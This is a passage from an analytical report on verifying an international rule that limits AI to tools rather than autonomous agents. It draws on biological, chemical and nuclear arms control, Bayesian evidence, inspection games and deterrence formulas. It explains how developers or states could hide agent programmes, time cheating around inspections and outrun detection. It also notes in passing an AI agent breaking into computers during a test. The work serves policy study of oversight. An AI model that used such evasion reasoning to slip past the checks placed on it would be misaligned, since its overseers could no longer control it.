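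Intelligence agencies could look for all of these signs without the other side's consent. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among their six main ways to verify an agreement and treat satellite images only as a supplement. They warn that intelligence work is adversarial, that its effectiveness is unclear, and that third parties cannot easily check the results. An agency may also lose its source if it reveals how it learned something.

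Human informants may become more valuable as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make it cheap to gather intelligence by technical means but flood the world with disinformation and noise. An informant could also explain what the programme is for, which no satellite image can show. However, if a project has only five trusted members, none of them may ever become an informant.

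### When two weak signs are really one

No single sign is conclusive, so a verifier has to combine several. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a permanent system for this, modelled on money-laundering detection, that would track key points in AI infrastructure and look for preparations for large training runs. Such a system could easily overstate the evidence if it counted related signs as independent.

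Suppose that 2 per cent of AI companies have a hidden agent programme. A verifier learns that one company has bought many ordinary servers to run simulated computers, and that it is recruiting people to build simulated workplaces. Half of the guilty companies show each sign, but so do a tenth of the innocent ones. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

odds after the sign = odds before × *P*(sign | guilty) ÷ *P*(sign | innocent)

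The odds start at 2 to 98. The evidence from the servers multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, which gives 10 to 98, a probability of 9 per cent. If the two signs are independent among both guilty and innocent companies, the evidence from recruitment multiplies the odds by 5 again, which gives 50 to 98, a probability of 34 per cent.

But a company that tests other people's software would also buy the servers and hire the staff. Suppose that, among companies with the servers, 60 per cent of the innocent ones are recruiting, compared with 80 per cent of the guilty ones. The recruitment then multiplies the odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, and the probability rises from 9 to 12 per cent. For 1,000 companies, of which 20 are guilty, the results are:

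| | Guilty companies with both signs | Innocent companies with both signs | Chance that a company with both is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| Correlated signs | 8 | 59 | 12% |

A verifier who overlooked the correlation would think that one in three of these companies was guilty, when the true figure was one in eight. Publicly accusing them all would catch 8 guilty companies but also accuse 59 innocent ones. If the accused were states, a few false accusations could end the agreement.

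Epoch AI had the same problem when it estimated chip smuggling. It used evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of chips for sale in China. Some of the servers that reporters found for sale in China may be ones that, according to American prosecutors, employees of the manufacturer Supermicro helped divert. Epoch AI could not tell how many, so adding the two totals would have counted some chips twice. Intelligence reports can overlap in the same way if several agencies rely on one informant.

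The verifier would learn more from evidence unrelated to software testing. If a confidential report from an engineer was independent of the other signs and multiplied the odds by 5, it would raise the probability of a hidden programme from 12 to 40 per cent. That is too low for an accusation but high enough to justify an inspection. Before inspecting, the verifier could ask the company for its contracts with testing customers, which an innocent company should be able to produce within a day.

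## What does the ban on biological weapons teach?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets a state grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Both uses require much the same organisms, equipment and skills, so an inspector who finds a secret laboratory still has to work out what it is for. AI raises a similar problem, because the same data centre can train either a tool or an agent. The treaty has been in force for half a century, long enough to see how such a ban works in practice.

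### A ban on purposes

Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Under this test, a hospital laboratory may keep a vial of anthrax to check its diagnoses, but it could not justify keeping a tonne.

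The treaty's ban names no organism or technique, so it doesn't go out of date. Its negotiators worked before genetic engineering was practical, yet it covers engineered bacteria. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair of talks on the treaty warned in August 2026 about AI-designed viruses never seen in nature. A state that made one as a weapon would breach the ban, even though it was written 54 years earlier. Caps on computing power, by contrast, lose much of their effect within a few years.

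However, inspectors cannot see a facility's purpose. A vaccine maker grows bacteria in steel tanks, concentrates them, and may test the vaccine by exposing animals to the live germ. A weapons maker does most of the same things. An inspector can look for odd signs, such as a plant with far more capacity than its market needs or a vaccine factory with nowhere to fill the vials, but a careful violator would avoid these signs.

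### Fifty years without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system. A state that suspects another of violating it can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

In 1991, member states asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether any technical methods could verify compliance. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assesses 21 methods, from satellite images to interviews, sampling and medical examinations. The experts agreed that no single method could reliably separate permitted from prohibited work. They expected some combinations of methods to do better, though other combinations might add new weaknesses. Canada and the Netherlands had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical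 pilot plant. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. But none of them was trying to hide a weapons programme, so the trials did not test whether inspectors could find one.

A paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) records general support for a follow-up group. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chair had a 218-page compromise text with compulsory declarations and site visits. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said no amendment could save it.

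The American negotiator gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001). He put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and said that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 of them and received 50 visits a year, a weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 would have a 0.5 per cent chance of a visit in any year. A violator would choose a site less likely to be visited.

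Mahley also argued that visits would endanger both trade secrets and work on defence against biological attack. The United States judged that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information. The VEREX experts had been less pessimistic and thought that some combinations of methods would help.

Supporters of the protocol had the more modest aim of using declarations, visits and investigations to make a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme. A summary published with Mahley's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), quotes another witness, Leonard, who thought that completing the imperfect protocol would enhance American security. The protocol also faced obstacles besides the United States. According to Mahley, one delegation wanted members to abolish their separate export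 controls once the protocol took effect, which the exporting countries were unlikely to accept.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when member states created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus and had hoped to finish in December 2025 but did not. By the end of its August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of it is binding until they agree on the whole text.

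The remaining disputes are old. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes deep disagreement over whether states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the last session for 7 to 11 December. According to a United Nations transcript, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that the whole process might implode without an agreement.

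Even if adopted, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would not create an inspection system. It recommends setting up another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the review conference due in 2032, 57 years after the treaty took effect. The draft would also enlarge the treaty's permanent staff from four people to seven.

In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged member states to use the unexpected opening and not dwell on the details of the proposal. The proposal had few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that American officials hardly mentioned verification at an event they held in Geneva in December 2025, and that they supplied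 no background papers.

### A leak in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded the work it banned. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but developed weapons alongside the army's laboratories. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which can cause the disease. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked the Soviet Union about it in 1980, but the treaty gave it no right to visit. Soviet doctors were still defending the meat explanation in 1988, and some Western scientists found it plausible.

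Local pathologists had meanwhile hidden tissue samples from the autopsies, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was to blame. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the military compound, in the direction the wind blew on 2 April 1979. At least 66 people died, as did animals in villages up to 50 kilometres away along the same line.

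The map proved that anthrax had escaped into the air, but not that the laboratory was making weapons. Meselson's team estimated that the leak might have been as small as a few milligrams and was probably less than a gram. A laboratory testing vaccines could have held that much.

Evidence of the Soviet programme's purpose came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large weapons programme behind the civilian front. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described factories designed to make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991. They knew from Pasechnik what to look for and saw much that alarmed them, but their hosts said the equipment was defensive.

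Whistleblowing took far longer here than a simple calculation would suggest. If 30,000 people worked in the programme and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government, someone would have come forward in 95 per cent of years. The first senior defector came forward only after about 15 years. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and the state controlled the borders and punished disclosure. An AI company in an open society would find it harder to keep employees silent, but a government programme might not.

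Inspections can also reassure a suspicious rival. Alibek had believed the Americans were cheating too, but he changed his mind after touring their former weapons sites in December 1991. Without inspections, an honest state had no good way to persuade such a rival that it was honest.

### Growth medium for 195 years

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare and destroy its biological weapons and sent inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere. (Iraq had signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only after the war.) Iraq admitted to some research but denied ever making weapons.

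The inspectors had already visited Al Hakam, the main factory, in 1991. Iraq said that the factory made animal feed. The inspectors suspected otherwise but had no proof, so they turned to trade records and asked other countries what they had sold to Iraq.

The answers showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing patients. But its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted at least 195 years. The medium spoils within a few years of opening. Hospitals also buy it in small packages, whereas much of Iraq's came in large drums. By April 1995, the inspectors still could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq claimed it had sent the missing medium to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it.

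That July, Iraq admitted to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads, and handed over crates of documents that it claimed to have just found on Kamel's chicken farm.

Inspectors could look for unexplained chip-hours at a data centre in the same way. The method worked well in Iraq because hospitals needed little growth medium and the amount was easy to estimate. Legitimate use is harder to estimate for an AI company, which can plausibly find a use for any number of chips.

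Iraq's case also shows that governments can read too much into missing material. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed all its biological agents, and in 2003 the United States and Britain cited the missing quantities in their case for war. They also relied on an informant who had invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared stocks in the early 1990s. The growth medium had shown in 1995 that Iraq's declaration was false, but neither it nor any other missing quantity could show what Iraq possessed in 2003.

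### The chemical alternative

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, keeps the test of purpose but adds quantity thresholds and inspections. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and amounts consistent with that purpose. It lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest schedule. Companies that make or use more than a set amount of those on the other two must declare them, and inspectors visit the plants.

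| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | A possible tool-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test | No peaceful justification | Type or amount does not fit a permitted purpose | Training or scaffold has no justification for a tool |
| Lists and limits | None | Three schedules, with amounts | Computing thresholds and approved models |
| Declarations | Annual, but nobody checks them | Compulsory and checked | Compulsory and checked |
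| Routine inspections | None | Yes | Yes, at large data centres |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 | To be decided |

The general test and the schedules each make up for the other's limits. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a nerve agent that was then on no schedule. It was already illegal under the general test because of its purpose, and member states added Novichoks to the strictest schedule the following year. The schedules list specific chemicals that inspectors can count, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

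Undeclared weapons have been a harder problem. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, yet the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

Mahley explained why this system would not transfer to biology. Only a limited number of plants, with recognisable equipment, can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could do some weapons work.

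The largest AI training runs resemble chemical production, because an undeclared data centre big enough for them would be suspicious in itself. But turning an existing model into an agent resembles biological work, because a few people could do it almost anywhere. Inspectors enforcing a tool-only rule could therefore borrow the chemical system for large training runs, but nobody has built a working inspection system for anything like turning models into agents.

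### How far does the comparison hold?

Lawmakers could keep the structure of Article I in a tool-only rule and forbid training, data and scaffolds of types and in quantities that have no justification for a tool. They would have to replace the words "peaceful purposes", because most autonomous general agents would have peaceful purposes, such as running a warehouse, and the rule would still forbid them. A product that suggests lines of code has no obvious need for a million rollouts in which the model manages a company's email and accounts, so its developer would have to explain them. The clause would also cover training methods invented later. As with vaccines, though, a clever developer could often supply an explanation.

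AI companies would have a stronger commercial reason to resist verification than drug companies did. The ban on biological weapons costs drug companies no sales, yet the protocol for verifying it still ran into trouble over their trade secrets. AI companies already sell agents and use them for their own research, so under a tool-only rule they would be defending a banned product as well as their secrets.

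Armies also had less reason to want biological weapons than they have to want AI agents. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, when the United States already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Germs work slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the side that releases them. An agent that can break into computers, as OpenAI's did during a test, would be useful to an army or a spy agency in peace as well as war.

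The skill needed to turn microbes into weapons does not multiply as the microbes do, which is one reason the Soviet programme needed so many people. Model weights, however, already contain much of the skill, and those of a small model fit on a memory stick. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both require states to destroy their weapons, and inspectors can watch a tonne of nerve agent burn. Inspectors who watched a developer delete a model would not learn how many copies remain.

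The taboo against biological weapons may be the hardest part of the ban to reproduce for AI agents. Revulsion at poison and disease in war is much older than the convention, and states had already banned the use of germ weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Few people feel that revulsion towards software that can build a web shop overnight. An engineer who would be horrified by a germ weapon and report it might be proud to have built an agent. A disaster could change that attitude, but verifiers cannot base their plans on one happening.

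Limits on AI would be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons in two respects. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, whereas fermenters and growth medium are ordinary goods with many makers. Data centres can also commit to records of their computations, which inspectors can later check by rerunning the computations, and biology has no equivalent.

### Failure of verification or success of a norm?

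Critics of the convention can point to the Soviet programme, which grew for more than 15 years under a treaty that the Soviet government had helped write. South Africa, also a member, ran a secret programme in the 1980s. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both countries deny. Critics could conclude that the ban restrained states that had little interest in such weapons and helped the others hide their programmes.

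The opposite reading is that the norm worked without inspectors. CBW Events counts it as an underlying success that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group in a message on 7 December that the treaty had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, and that it provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

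The evidence for the norm is weaker than it looks, because outsiders cannot tell a state that obeyed from one that hid its programme well. The near absence of biological attacks by states is firmer evidence, since victims and doctors would probably notice a large attack. But states may have held back because the weapons were of little use to them, and the record does not show how much the treaty contributed to their restraint.

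The pessimistic reading is more relevant to a tool-only rule, because companies and governments that badly want agents are more like the Soviet leadership than the many states that never wanted germ weapons. Still, the ban forced even the Soviet Union to hide its work behind a civilian front and lie about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Even without inspections, a ban on agents would at least end their open sale, since a company cannot secretly sell a product to millions of customers. But a company could still secretly use agents for its own research, and a government could secretly use them in its armed forces.

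## How much detection is enough to deter cheating?

No verifier will find every hidden agent, so the parties to a tool-only rule have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. American officials faced the same decision over Soviet missiles, and the standard they chose depends on both whether and when a violation is detected.

Paul Nitze led the American delegation early in the talks for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. He told the Senate that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

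This standard allows some cheating to go unnoticed. In a speech a week after the signing, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. According to the news report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told senators that a secret force would also become steadily less reliable.

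The treaty's inspectors missed 72 banned missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to three allies before the treaty took effect. The United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. The US government called this a probable violation but kept the treaty.

A hidden agent would be more useful to a cheating developer than a hidden missile would be to a cheating state, because the developer could test the agent on the servers that run it, and stored weights do not decay. The parties to a tool-only rule would also need their own definition of a significant violation. One agent that builds online shops hardly matters, but 10,000 agents doing AI research might. Small breaches can add up. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker expanded Nitze's standard to say that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

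### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a developer gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the verifier catches it, both compared with obeying the rule. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected result of cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Cheating is worse than obeying when this is below zero, which means that

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a company would lose three times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, deterring it takes a detection rate above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. But a government might believe that secretly building autonomous general agents would bring it lasting dominance, worth 99 times any sanction its rivals could impose. Deterring that government would take a detection rate above 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99 per cent. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that in 1979 American intelligence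 agencies gave their top rating, "high confidence", to any detection rate of 90 per cent or more.

Deterrence depends on what the potential cheat believes these values to be. Verification can also reduce *G* itself, because hiding takes resources. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) therefore counts both the chance of detection and the value of evasion when it estimates how well inspections deter cheating.

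*L* depends on what happens after a violation is detected. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article that Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had already distinguished measures that restore the situation as it would have been without a treaty from measures that go further. If a state secretly builds agents and its rivals respond only by building their own, the cheat is no worse off than if nobody had signed. In the extreme case *L* is zero, and the formula requires a detection rate above 100 per cent. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Stronger punishment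 also harms the injured side, which must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

A slow or uncertain response weakens deterrence in the same way. If the injured side acts on only half of the violations it detects, and the cheat otherwise keeps the gain, deterring the company in the first example requires a detection rate above 50 per cent instead of 25. The American government raised concerns about a Russian missile under the INF Treaty from 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Russia repeatedly denied any violation and that the United States called a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission only in October 2016. Russia went on to deploy several battalions of the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

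The formula also depends on an unstated assumption about whether a developer that is caught keeps its gain. Suppose a forbidden agent is worth $100 million to its developer and the fine is $80 million. If the developer loses the agent when caught, it pays the fine and gains nothing, so a detection rate of 56 per cent is enough to deter it. If the developer has already collected the $100 million, or has a copy of the agent that nobody can find, even certain detection leaves it $20 million ahead. This is why Nitze's standard includes denying the violator the benefit of cheating.

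### When should inspectors come?

A real developer also chooses when to cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys a rule, and that party plans any violation strategically.

One of the games in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) applies to the coding company. Suppose an annual audit always exposes a violation, and inspectors can make one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without the visit, a company that started cheating in January would have 12 months before the audit. If it knew the visit would come at mid-year, it could cheat undetected for six months, starting either in January or just after the visit.

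The inspectors do best by choosing the date of the extra visit at random, with probabilities of one third, one half and one sixth for the first, second and third quarters. Whenever the company starts cheating, it can then expect at most 5.5 months before it is caught. If the forbidden agent earns the company $10 million a month, a fine above $55 million makes cheating unprofitable. If the extra visit misses half of all violations, even the best inspection plan allows up to 8 months of cheating on average, so the fine must exceed $80 million.

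Keeping the visit's date secret helps only a little here, since it saves two weeks compared with a fixed mid-year visit. The annual audit that never fails helps more, but a tool-only rule has no such audit. An agent that passed as a tool in one audit might also pass the next, so there would be no limit on how long the company could profit.

Inspectors can gain by announcing their strategy and committing to it, according to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's survey *Chapter 51 Inspection games*. A verifier could publish its inspection probabilities and keep only the dates secret, so companies would know that cheating is not worth the risk.

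*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, applies a similar idea in cryptography to a participant who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. In one of its methods, one side prepares several encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one at random to check them. A cheat who corrupts a single copy escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened. Two copies give a 50 per cent chance of detection, and ten give 90 per cent. Two copies would deter the company that risks three times its possible gain, while deterring the government that hopes to gain 99 times what it risks would take more than 100.

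This takes much less computation than guaranteeing security against every attack. But it works only against someone who fears exposure, and a government ready to break a treaty openly doesn't fear it. Aumann and Lindell's methods also almost never accuse an honest participant, whereas an alarm about a suspected agent may well be false.

### Can a response come in time?

Nuclear inspectors have long planned around breakout time. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger report that these times range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes a similar deadline in an inspection game, called the "critical time", which is the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose.

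AI models also differ in how close they are to a forbidden autonomous general agent. The table assumes that inspectors have a 1 in 30 chance of making a surprise visit on any given day, that they always recognise a violation, and that governments then need ten days to stop it.

| Route to a forbidden agent | Time needed | Chance of a visit before it is finished | Chance of a visit at least ten days before |
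|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large model from scratch on 10,000 chips | 90 days | 95% | 93% |
| Train a small existing model to operate a desktop, on 16 chips | 14 days | 38% | 13% |
| Fine-tune a capable assistant on existing demonstrations and add a scaffold | 1 day | 3% | 0% |

The first row makes only one optimistic assumption about training from scratch, which is that inspectors know where the chips are. The case in the third row would be hopeless even if they did. Network taps that watch the company's servers all day would make inspectors more likely to notice cheating, but wouldn't give them more time to act. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

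Late detection can still be useful if the agent's value builds up slowly. An agent that runs a business or does research produces value over months and needs chips throughout, so a verifier that shuts the chips down in the second week denies the developer most of the benefit. But that shutdown would come too late to stop an agent that needs only a day to break into a bank.

### False alarms and excuses

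Suppose that an honest developer faces a probability *f* of a false accusation, with the same loss *L*. Obeying the rule then has an expected cost of *f* × *L*, and the condition becomes

*p* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If *L* is three times *G*, a 10 per cent rate of false accusations raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 25 to 32.5 per cent. The verifier could reduce the needed rate to about 11 per cent by raising *L* to 99 times *G*. But honest developers would then expect to lose almost ten times what a successful cheat gains, and few would accept such a rule voluntarily.

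O'Neill showed that better detection can make alarms less convincing, because potential cheats know about the improvement and fewer of them break the rule. Suppose that 20 per cent of developers cheat under a system that catches 60 per cent of them and falsely accuses 10 per cent of the rest. An alarm is then genuine 60 per cent of the time. If a new system catches 80 per cent of cheats and falsely accuses only 5 per cent of other developers, it might deter so many that only 2 per cent still cheat. Only about a quarter of alarms would then be genuine, even though the new system deters more cheating and makes fewer errors.

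Governments have made false accusations too. In 1987, American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. President Reagan sided with the accusers. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and a better correction for the site's geology. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, believes the accusation was partly meant to reduce pressure for a complete test ban.

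Smaller disputes under the INF Treaty ended more quietly. The Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers in a way the treaty forbade, but changed its practice after talks in the joint commission. In March 1990 it refused for ten days to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory, until the inspectors changed their procedures. Hafemeister attributes most such breaches to sloppiness and disagreement about procedure.

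A tool-only rule would need a similar way to settle unexplained results, but a much faster one. If a re-run of the coding company's work did not match its records, the parties might proceed as follows:

1. The company suspends the work in question at once, and both sides look for a technical fault.
2. If they find none within a day, the company gives the secure evaluation facility the underlying records.
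3. If the records do not explain the mismatch, inspectors visit the site and question the engineers.
4. A panel appointed in advance decides whether the cause was a fault or a breach, or that nobody can tell.
5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach, from extra inspections to the loss of chips.

Daley also calls for a rapid challenge process and for graduated consequences, such as suspending access to each other's markets. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so a company could not escape at the second step by withholding its records.

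A dishonest company could still blame every mismatch on faulty equipment. Trials before the agreement takes effect would show how often equipment fails when no one is cheating. If these failures cause an average of two unexplained mismatches a month, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 900. The parties could agree that a company exceeding a threshold like this faces a full inspection, even if it has a plausible excuse for each mismatch.

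### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors who look harder for violations also see more that is unrelated to the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often fail to agree for this reason. A deal needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same transparency may help a rival plan an attack. No agreement is possible if one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal. Fear of such misuse is reasonable, since American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

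The United States has had this fear too. Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of finding every hidden missile. The US government did not want them because Soviet inspectors could then have inspected American sites the same way.

Daley describes the superpowers' negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. If each inspection had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a violation, three would give a 27 per cent chance of catching a cheat and seven would give 52 per cent. By the simple formula, three would deter a state that stood to lose three times its possible gain, and seven would deter one that stood to lose about as much as it could gain. But both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results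 of such a calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley expects the problem to be worse for AI. Records of chip use may reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres serve its armed forces. Better software finds more violations in these records, but also more secrets. The inspected side therefore releases less, the other side becomes more suspicious, and domestic opponents of the agreement demand still more access. As a partial remedy, Daley wants each side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

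This trade-off is the central political challenge for some AI agreements, according to Harack and colleagues. It is worse for a tool-only rule than for a cap on computing, because checking a tool-only rule requires a person or trusted machine to read the model's rollouts and work with its weights.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely less on agreements and inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not let a rival dominate the world through AI. They expect each state to threaten sabotage and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack power plants or, as a last resort,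 bomb data centres.

Sabotage would meet Nitze's test if it destroyed the forbidden system before its owner could benefit, and it needs no consent from the other side. However, a state must still know when to strike. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, because chips and buildings reveal little about a breakthrough in algorithms. He warns that a misjudgement could provoke an unnecessary attack. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line a rival may not cross must be clearer and come earlier.

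The threat must also be believable. A government that would not risk war over a rival's data centre gains nothing by threatening to bomb it, and Iklé's cheat would count on that hesitation. Sabotage is even weaker against the conversion of tools into agents, because sixteen chips in an office are a poor target and destroying them does not destroy copies of the weights. MAIM is therefore most plausible against huge training projects, which are also what ordinary verification detects best.

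### What would the parties give up?

If inspectors cannot reliably recognise an agent, the parties have five main choices:

| Choice | What the verifier checks | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit computing, with a safety margin | Operations and chip-hours | Large models that are harmless, and protection against small agents |
| Permit only listed work | Whether each job matches the list | Quick, unregistered experiments |
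| Cap the capability of tools | What a model can do after a set effort to convert it | Many of the most useful general assistants |
| Raise penalties | The same evidence as before | Fairness to developers whom the verifier wrongly accuses |
| Accept small undetected violations | Only large-scale work | Protection against harm that a few agents can do |

The safety margin in a computing limit has to allow for more efficient methods as well as measurement error. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year and the parties revise the limit every two years, the limit must start at one-ninth of the danger point. A limit that low would prohibit much harmless work at first.

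A list of permitted work does not solve the problem of speed, because a company can switch from a listed scaffold to an unlisted one in an afternoon.

Penalties have practical limits. To reduce the necessary detection rate from 50 to 10 per cent, the parties would have to raise *L* from one to nine times the gain. A start-up cannot pay a fine larger than everything it owns, although its directors could lose their licences or go to prison. Rivals can punish a powerful state only by harming themselves as well.

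Accepting small violations is closest to what Nitze did. It makes sense if the danger grows with the number of agents, because running a large number takes many chips and is harder to hide. But if one capable agent could cripple a power grid, hiding one would not be comparable to hiding a few missiles that nobody can test.

Only the cap on capability lengthens breakout time. If the strongest permitted model were so weak that a developer needed 90 days of training to make it an agent, the inspectors in the earlier example would have a 93 per cent chance of arriving in time, compared with none if the training took a day. Such a cap would require a major sacrifice, because it would rule out assistants that companies already sell. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of a capable open model could also keep using them, so a cap on new models would add little breakout time unless governments dealt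 with the models already in circulation.
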